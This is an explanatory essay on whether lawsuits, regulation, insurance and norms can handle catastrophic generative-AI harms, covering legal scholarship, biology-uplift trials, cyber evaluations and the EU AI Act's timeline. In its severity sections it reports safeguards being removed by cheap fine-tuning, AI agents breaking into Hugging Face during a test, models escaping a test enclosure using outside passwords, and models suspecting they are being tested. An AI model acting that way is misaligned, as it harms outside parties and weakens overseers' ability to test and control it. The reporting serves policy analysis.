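# Why existing legal and social safeguards may be insufficient for catastrophic harms from generative AI

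## The argument and its terms

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from very large collections of examples and uses them to produce text, images, computer code or actions. The most familiar kind is the language model, which writes a continuation of the text it is given and powers chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Societies already limit dangerous conduct through lawsuits, criminal charges, licensing, higher insurance premiums and the disapproval of colleagues and customers. Some legal scholars argue that these safeguards may not be enough for the largest harms that generative AI could cause.

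A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, explain a physics problem and find a fault in a program, and other companies build their own products on it. An agent is a model with access to software tools that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. It may read files, run programs and send messages for hours before anyone checks what it has done. The company that trains a model is its developer, and the company or person that puts it to use is its deployer. These are often different firms, in which case the developer could have made the model safer but may have no dealings with the people it harms.

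A model develops its abilities during training instead of having each one programmed in, and some of them surprise its developers. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, gives the example of a chess program that picked up notions of king safety and threat at a certain point in its training, though researchers dispute whether language models gain abilities in jumps like this. Kolt also notes that testers find only the abilities they test for. This matters more for law than the dispute does, because a regulator who asks what a model can do will get an incomplete answer even from an honest developer.

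### What counts as catastrophic

The law has no settled definition of catastrophic harm, but in June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a usable one in a discussion draft of an AI bill. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The harm must come from a model that helps someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack, or takes harmful action on its own without meaningful human oversight. The draft is not law. Its sponsors split it up, and its safety rules went into a separate bill that was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared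 Committee this Summer* (2026).

This threshold is low, and it covers harms ranging from a train crash that injures fifty-one people to an engineered pandemic that kills millions. Courts and insurers have long experience with losses near the bottom of that range, so their record there is weak evidence of how they would handle losses near the top.

Because the definition covers only "foreseeable" harms, it also excludes the unforeseen ones that worry Kolt. Its three routes do not include slow damage to elections or public trust, which Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), count among the society-wide risks of AI.

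### What a safeguard does

A safeguard can do five things. At a plant that stores an explosive solvent, it may prevent an explosion, as a permit does if it caps how much solvent the plant can hold. It may detect danger, as when an inspector finds a corroded tank. It may deter carelessness, because the owner knows a court can make him pay. After an explosion, it may compensate the injured, or it may correct the fault so that the next plant does not explode for the same reason. Most safeguards do several of these things, but none does all five well.

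Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. Under negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care; under strict liability, they need only show that the defendant caused the harm. A judgment compensates the injured person, and the prospect of one discourages harmful conduct. Lawsuits can also reveal badly designed AI. Arbel and colleagues describe them as an early warning system, since an injured person can sue without waiting for a legislature to act.

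Criminal law mostly deters harm. It also prevents some harm when police arrest people who are still planning it, but it seldom compensates victims. Regulation is the main tool for preventing harm, through licences, tests and bans, and for detecting it, through inspections and compulsory reports. Agencies can also order companies to correct faults. Insurance compensates victims even when the person who caused the harm has little money. It also deters carelessness when insurers charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. Social norms include professional standards, engineers' consciences and companies' fear of damaging their reputations. They work quickly and cost little, but they do not compensate victims.

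Before-the-fact safeguards, such as licences and inspections, act before harm occurs, while after-the-fact safeguards, such as lawsuits and prosecutions, respond to it. The two categories overlap because the threat of a lawsuit influences people before anybody sues.

### The premises

The argument comes in many versions. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Severity: some harms from generative AI could be catastrophic.
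2. Speed: these harms, or the technology itself, may move faster than the institutions that respond to them.
3. Breadth: one system has many uses, and they cross the boundaries of rules that legislators wrote for one activity at a time.
4. Failed conditions: existing safeguards depend on conditions, such as a wrongdoer whom someone can identify or a defendant who can pay, and in the catastrophic cases those conditions fail.
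5. Remedy: new safeguards would do better, at an acceptable cost.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the conditions safeguards need will fail. Severity by itself proves little, since dams and chemical plants can kill thousands of people and nobody concludes from this alone that the law cannot govern them. Speed and breadth are reasons to expect the conditions to fail, but there are others. For example, a company may be unable to pay a ten-billion-dollar judgment even if the harm arrived slowly. So a critic who shows that legislatures have kept pace with AI has answered only one of these reasons.

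For the argument to hold, the conditions must also fail in catastrophic cases specifically. If courts struggle with chatbots that defame people, they may or may not have the same difficulty with an attack on a power grid.

Someone can accept every premise before the remedy premise and still oppose new law. A licensing agency might be slow, mistaken, or too close to the companies it oversees, and governments might do more good by spending the money on hospitals and backup systems. Under the remedy premise, a catastrophe must be likely enough to justify the cost of the precaution, but it need not be probable. A cheap safeguard can therefore rest on much weaker evidence than an expensive one.

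### Three meanings of "insufficient"

People who call the law insufficient may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

One claim is that the law lacks a rule. When Kolt wrote, there was a public database of safety incidents involving AI systems in use, but he found none for incidents during research and development. Anyone can check for such a gap by reading the law in force, and a legislature can fill it with a statute.

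Another is that the law has a rule but authorities enforce it too weakly to matter, or not at all. A fraudster who clones a voice, for example, is still committing fraud. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enforcement will keep up with AI, because courts are likely to be overworked and under-resourced, harms will often be hard to trace to a particular wrongdoer, enforcement may be slow even once someone has found the wrongdoer, and penalties may be too small to deter. They take these problems as reasons for oversight before harm occurs, but that inference seems too quick for at least some of them. Overworked courts are as much a reason to appoint more judges as to create a licensing agency, which could be overworked too.

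Kolt's boldest claim is that no after-the-fact rule could work, however well written and enforced. He imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation infrastructure, kill people on the scale of September 11 or worse, and set off a devastating geopolitical conflict. He argues that no sum of money could make up for the losses, so the only appropriate course is to try to prevent them.

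The example shows that compensation would fail, but not yet that deterrence would, because deterrence works before the attack. A company that expects to be ruined may secure its system carefully even though its ruin would compensate nobody. An argument that deterrence would also fail needs a further reason why the threat of ruin has no effect. The company may have little to lose compared with the damage it could do, or may doubt that anyone would trace the harm to it. Or the person responsible may want the harm to happen. These are claims about particular people and firms, and each needs its own evidence.

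Keeping the three claims apart also shows which of them a given piece of evidence supports. A successful prosecution for AI-assisted fraud is good evidence that a rule exists and that someone enforces it, but it is not evidence about a harm too large for any court to repair.

### Arbel, Tokson and Lin: regulate the technology

Arbel and colleagues open with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked a Meta language model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent roughly $200 on further training that removed the safeguards, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues concede that getting instructions is not the hard part of making a biological weapon. They are concerned about control, because a few people with a small budget had undone a leading developer's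 precautions.

They conclude that legal doctrine developed around existing technologies and is "ill-equipped" for highly capable AI. They use "systemic regulation" to mean rules on the technology itself, including its research, training and testing, as well as on uses such as credit scoring or hiring. An IBM representative had urged Congress to regulate only the uses, which they call a grave mistake for four reasons. First, many risks are present wherever the technology runs, so restricting particular uses would not remove them. Second, separate statutes for every risk would be slow and costly to pass and would leave gaps. Third, a general-purpose system will not remain limited to the uses its developer intended, and it is difficult to contain after release because copying it costs little. Fourth, new harms will appear that legislators did not foresee, and oversight of the technology could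 still catch some of them.

These grounds mostly support the breadth premise, but better for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones. Several of the article's examples of built-in risk, such as job losses and discrimination by systems that sort people using historical data, are serious but fall outside the House draft's definition. The authors do not consider a large-scale calamity likely, and they consider extinction even less likely. They knew of no expert who thought GPT-4, the leading language model at the time, could cause either.

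Arbel and colleagues therefore base their case for precaution on uncertainty. They recommend maximin, a rule for choosing when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, which selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If $U(a,s)$ is the value of policy $a$ in state $s$ of the world, maximin selects the policy with the highest value of $\min_s U(a,s)$. The formula doesn't use probabilities, which is convenient when nobody knows them, but it also gives a very remote catastrophe as much weight as a probable one. A strict reading could justify banning AI research altogether. Arbel and colleagues say they do not want a ban. They apply the rule to "plausible" worst cases, but deciding which cases are plausible requires a judgement about probability.

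Their central proposal is to require a developer to get a licence before building a new system or applying one in a new context. The developer would have to justify the system on grounds such as safety and accuracy. Oversight would start with the system's architecture and objectives and continue through training and testing to release. To show how much can go wrong before release, they cite an OpenAI experiment in which a programming error reversed the sign of the training objective, so the model learned to produce the output that people rated worst. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the error only when it had finished.

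Alongside the licence, they propose public funding for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue goals compatible with human interests. They also recommend caution about releasing models for anyone to copy and modify, and precautionary limits or bans on systems that improve themselves or act with great autonomy. They would keep lawsuits, with a clear path for victims to bring claims. They argue only that after-the-fact enforcement is not enough on its own, not that it cannot work.

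### Kolt: prepare for the event nobody expects

A black swan, in the sense Nassim Taleb popularized, is an event that is rare, extreme in its impact, and easy to explain only afterwards. Kolt uses "algorithmic black swan" for one that arises from the widespread use of unsafe AI. He compares these to the COVID-19 pandemic, among other events, though he notes that Taleb himself objected to calling the pandemic a black swan.

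Kolt argues that developers may fail to guard against such events because competition rewards the company that releases first and because much of the harm falls on others. Suppose an AI tool writes code with a security hole. The programmer who used the tool ends up with a worse product, but the people who later use that product suffer most, and they never chose the tool. They would struggle to hold the tool's developer responsible, since the programmer also failed to check the code. Each of them may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and the total loss may exceed what any single company or insurer could pay. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and Kolt compares this one to carbon emissions.

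This explanation of how the conditions for liability might fail is more concrete than a general remark about overworked courts, but it fits some disasters better than others. Reluctance to sue is a problem when a million people lose fifty dollars each. The families of people killed in a single attack would have strong reasons to sue, and their obstacles would be proof and the defendant's ability to pay.

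Kolt then examined the rules that American and European officials were proposing and found that they did too little about general-purpose systems, the spread of AI to people who would misuse it, and damage to social and political institutions. Part of this finding is out of date, because he worked mainly from a 2022 text of the EU AI Act, and the version adopted in 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. The finding also concerns proposed rules, not existing ones. Neither article has a part on existing tort or criminal law, so the claim that those bodies of law would fail in a catastrophe needs support from elsewhere.

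Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", a set of five principles for regulators. The first is to anticipate large-scale harm as well as immediate harm. The second is to spread effort over measures that would not all fail together. For example, governments might subsidise safety work, require chipmakers to vet their customers, and have developers limit access to their strongest systems. Rules should also work at scale. Requiring a person to oversee automated decisions becomes prohibitively expensive when a system makes many of them quickly, and Kolt expects regulators to need AI tools of their own.

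His fourth principle is experimentation. Regulators could pay bounties to people who find flaws in high-risk systems, randomly assign participants to groups with different rewards, and compare what each group finds. They could then plant flaws and see whether anyone finds them. His fifth principle is that cost-benefit analysis should give more weight to worst-case outcomes. This is a weaker requirement than maximin because it still counts ordinary costs and benefits.

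Kolt argues that people can reduce the risk from unpredictable events without forecasting any particular one, as experts in public health and financial regulation try to do. This argument is convincing for independent layers of protection, which may work against a failure that no one imagined, but less convincing for tests or licences based on a list of known dangers.

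## How severe the harm could be

The severity premise requires only that generative AI could cause one harm above the House draft's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. No publicly known event has proved this, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of reports of smaller incidents, tests of what models can do, and specialists' opinions. Incident reports describe actual harm, but it is usually minor. Tests can probe much more dangerous abilities, but they don't show that anyone would use them successfully. Specialists therefore have to rely mostly on judgement to assess whether those abilities could lead to harm above the threshold.

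### Reported incidents

For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues collected reports from two public databases of AI incidents and kept the 499 in which a generative system was at fault. Two of them classified the incidents by hand. They practised on a random tenth, worked through the rest separately, and settled disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded who suffered, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

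The way people used the systems contributed to 301 of the incidents, and 198 involved malicious use. Faults in development and testing, such as a model's tendency to invent facts, contributed to 118. Many of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of real people. Fraudsters used them to impersonate company executives, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. Most of the harm fell on people who had not used the system at all. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had instead found that most of the harm fell on direct users and little of it was malicious.

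Fraud and defamation are far below the House draft's threshold. Li and colleagues classified harms by type, not size, so their counts don't show how deaths or losses are distributed. They warn that the sample is probably not representative, because the public may over-report sensational cases such as deepfakes and companies have little reason to publish problems found during development. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they mostly miss harms that build up over years.

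The main difficulty is that small incidents are a poor guide to the size of the largest ones, and better reporting would not solve it. A geologist who has recorded 499 minor tremors knows that a fault is active but can't conclude that it will never produce a major earthquake. The 198 malicious cases are good evidence that some people will use these systems to hurt others, but whether the systems could help them do something far worse than fraud depends on what the systems can do.

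### Biology: what the laboratory trial found

Arbel and colleagues' example of a model giving advice on the 1918 influenza virus does not show whether an untrained person could act on such advice. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom from reading. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could make up for a lack of this knowledge.

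In a randomized controlled trial in the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know who had used a model.

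Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is imprecise. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with the models either hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

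Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the one they had committed to in advance. But when they divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a tenfold one looks very unlikely for these people with these models.

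Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for a task that required choosing pieces of DNA and then joining them. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right materials and only 12 finished, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many people had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

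Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis attributes part of the failure to the models' advice rather than the participants' practical skill, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Skill remains a barrier, since 17 of the 29 still failed, and people who got the planning right may have been more able than the rest.

Trained scientists are a concern as well as novices. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists whose use of them could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories abroad, according to a *New York Times* analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *New York Times*. A trial of undergraduates can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist. The trial's fully stocked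 laboratory also made the task easier than it would be for an attacker, while its eight-week limit made it harder, since an attacker could keep trying for a year.

### Newer biology studies

Studies done on paper or on a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) as novices with only the internet, on computer-based problems that took up to 13 hours. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets with an expert baseline. Most of their answers were still wrong, however. *Novice Uplift?* (thinkingaides), a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at roughly 5% without models and 17% with them.

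Anthropic's experiments follow the same pattern. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that a 2024 test of basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later exercise, participants had up to two days to plan the acquisition of biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. The exercise tested only planning, not practical skill, access to materials or persistence.

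The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with stronger models as future work. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, but the work took four people more than a year, and at that pace the models are out of date before anyone publishes the results.

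### Developers' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

In the meantime, developers test their models before release and compare the scores with their own thresholds. OpenAI has two in this field. It rates a model High if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole engineering process without a person.

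OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, High but not Critical. Astra scored about 56% on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, compared with about 31% for a strong human expert. It passed the expert mark on three of the four tests for High. But OpenAI thinks two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative, and Astra passed one of them only because OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI calls the High rating a precaution and says that laboratory studies might change it. The rating therefore means that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would seriously help a novice, which is a much weaker claim than saying a novice could make a weapon with it.

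Anthropic decided in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed CB-2, the company's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers help with novel weapons. It had asked teams of experts to work on difficult biological problems with the model. According to passages of Anthropic's system card quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders have never given a team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But they also estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model.

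The commentator agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an update to that threshold. There is some outside scrutiny. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and a third organisation tested the underlying model before release.

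A known pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the finding about novel weapons is not very reassuring. The question about known threats is less settled, but it matters more for judging how severe the harm could be.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on computer attacks is more direct, because a test on a computer can measure the skill itself. AISI, a British government body, built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, and it estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's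 GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before.

The simulations leave out much of what protects a real company. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, whereas a real intruder has to get in. Nobody monitored the networks for intruders, the networks had no defensive tools, and AISI did not penalize the models for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had gained access, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

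The simulations also stop at the takeover, and taking over one small company does not cause a billion dollars of damage. To cause that much, an attacker would probably need a target that many others depend on, or a flaw that many targets share. Either might let one successful attack cause thousands of losses at once.

OpenAI's tests came closer to this. In September 2026 the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. One way a model can qualify is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before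 release. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by a security firm that worked with OpenAI, supports part of this. It reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. In the process, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely deployed database system, including the latest version, that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Because many organizations use the same database, a flaw like this could cause many losses at once.

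Yet Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results therefore do not confirm the most alarming part of the Critical rating, which concerns the best-protected systems. OpenAI and Irregular may both be right, since they tested different systems and may define "hardened" differently.

Defenders can use the same abilities. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round had left fewer and subtler flaws. The damage attackers can do depends partly on whether other software owners fix their flaws as quickly.

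A model might also attack a system that nobody told it to attack. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic measured this tendency by placing its models in a deliberately weakened enclosure and running more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the enclosure in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

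### Where specialists disagree

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to collect expert opinion, with more than ninety contributors. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues for treating it as a normal technology. Hong and colleagues cite the report for the claims that AI-driven biological risk is among the most important emerging risks to study, and that too little research has examined whether high test scores translate into real ability in a laboratory. People can accept both claims and still disagree about how large the danger is.

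Much of the disagreement about biological risk is about tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. According to enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots currently have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as models built specifically for biological research advance. Quite a few scientists consider current precautions adequate, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

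Endy and SecureBio disagree less than they seem to, because Endy is discussing the risk today, while SecureBio is considering whether to rely on a barrier that could fall. Anthropic combines the two positions when it describes biological misuse as a low-probability, high-impact scenario.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the Active Site trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

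A doubling is much less than a fivefold rise, and a rough calculation suggests a possible reason for the forecasters' lower figure. Suppose novices account for a share $f$ of the present risk, their part grows fivefold, and everything else stays the same. The total risk then grows by a factor of $1 + 4f$, which equals 2 when $f$ is one quarter. On this reading, most of the present risk comes from skilled people, accidents or other sources that the trial doesn't measure. The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, and a very small probability is still small after it doubles.

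### Four years without a catastrophe

A sceptic can reply that ChatGPT has been on sale or free to use since November 2022 and nothing catastrophic has happened. Four years is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that the probability $p$ of a catastrophe is the same every year and that the years are independent. The chance of four quiet years is then $(1-p)^4$. To find the values of $p$ that the record excludes at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

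$$(1-p)^4 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53.$$

The quiet years therefore rule out only a yearly probability above about 53%. At 10% a year, which most people would find intolerable, four quiet years in a row would still happen about 66% of the time. It would take 29 quiet years to rule out probabilities above 10%, and about 300 to rule out those above 1%. Anyone who believes the risk is small needs some other reason, though these figures don't suggest that the true probability is near 53%.

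Even this weak conclusion assumes that the probability stays constant, and the systems have been changing too fast for that. If only the fourth year's models could have caused a catastrophe, the four-year record amounts to one year without a catastrophe, which rules out only a probability above 95% for that year. It places no limit on the probability in the fifth year unless that year's models resemble the fourth year's.

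The cyber results suggest they may not. No model had finished AISI's 32-step attack before April 2026, so the quiet years before then are poor evidence about models that can. Dangerous abilities also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI estimates that the best of these trail the leading closed models in cyber ability by only 4 to 7 months. But the yearly risk could equally have fallen, if safeguards and software repairs have improved faster than the models' abilities.

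We would learn more from the four years without a catastrophe if we knew how many people had seriously tried to cause one. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. Some people have at least made worrying requests, including the users Anthropic blocked. If hundreds of capable groups had tried to use these models for mass murder and all had failed, that would be substantial evidence of safety, but if almost nobody had tried, we would still know very little about what happens when somebody does.

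## Whether AI moves faster than the law

People who say that AI moves too fast for the law may mean that models improve quickly, that their use spreads quickly, or that a single incident is over quickly, and each of these strains a different safeguard.

Rapid improvement in AI causes the most trouble for people who write detailed rules. If a statute lists the tests a model must pass, those tests may be out of date before the statute takes effect. Rapid spread weakens safeguards that depend on experience. Judges work out what reasonable care requires by deciding cases, and insurers set premiums from past claims, so both do better when a product reaches a thousand customers well before it reaches a billion. A rapid incident leaves too little time for people who would have to step in while it is happening, such as a supervisor, a police officer or a judge who could order a company to stop. Speed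 matters much less for compensation, because the victim can still sue a year later.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. They usually argue that the gap is growing because technology is speeding up while deadlocked legislatures, cumbersome agency procedures and slow courts hold the law back. As a result, some new activities fall under rules that don't fit them, or under no rules at all.

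The Collingridge dilemma is about knowledge as well as speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the knowledge arrives late because an early technology is still changing shape, and its effects become evident only as companies build products on it and many people use them.

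A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because in a technology's first month it would have to guess at the effects. For example, the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

Collingridge thought some control was possible, and Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, such as keeping alternative technologies available, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preventing any one technology from becoming too entrenched to change. Language models only partly meet these standards. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it for every customer at once, which a carmaker can't do with cars it has sold. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from the people who have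 downloaded it, and even a hosted model becomes harder to switch off as more businesses depend on it.

### How fast models improve

The best-known measure of improvement is METR's task horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on work that takes a person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

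GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By the spring of 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{16 \times 60}{4} \approx 7.9,$$

or about eight in three years. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

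The individual figures are very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy". The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at a doubling every four months, so the chart can't show whether progress sped up in the last few months. It can still show that progress was fast, since even 5 hours is 75 times GPT-4's horizon. When METR (2026) measured 14 of the models again on a larger set of tasks, most of the new estimates also fell within the earlier intervals.

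A more serious limitation is that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of people's work. METR's November update therefore included tasks that require judgement. In one of them, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work. He also points out that OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Four months is a short time in which to identify a trend, but the slower growth is reason enough not to treat the benchmark as a measure of what models do at work.

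The length of a task also does not measure its danger. A model that can do a week of bookkeeping may pose no threat, while one short command can delete a company's records. The horizon is more relevant to harms that require many steps, such as the network attack AISI simulated. Legislators can infer from it that models are changing quickly, but not which changes call for a new rule.

### How long the European Union took

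The EU AI Act is a good test of the pacing problem because it regulates general-purpose models directly. Except for the proposal date, the dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Stage | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
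| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | Rules begin for listed high-risk uses | 80 |
| August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 88 |

GPT-4 came out in month 23 and Mythos Preview in month 60, so all eight doublings happened after the proposal and before the Commission could fine a developer of general-purpose models.

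But 64 months somewhat overstates the delay. Developers had legal duties from month 52, although the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). These powers took effect days after news of the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission used them within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on either 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some requests concerned safety, security and independent testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

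A request for information is an early step, after which the Commission can test a model itself and impose fines. In late November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Understaffing may be part of the reason, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Hiring would fix a staff shortage better than a new statute would, as with overworked courts.

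The main set of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules was due in August 2026 but was delayed because the technical standards that companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. Parliament and the member states agreed the following May (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*), and the amendments were in effect by 27 July 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The EU can therefore change a law in about eight months when a deadline is approaching. Writing the detailed standards took longer, and such standards are also the rules most likely to become obsolete as models improve.

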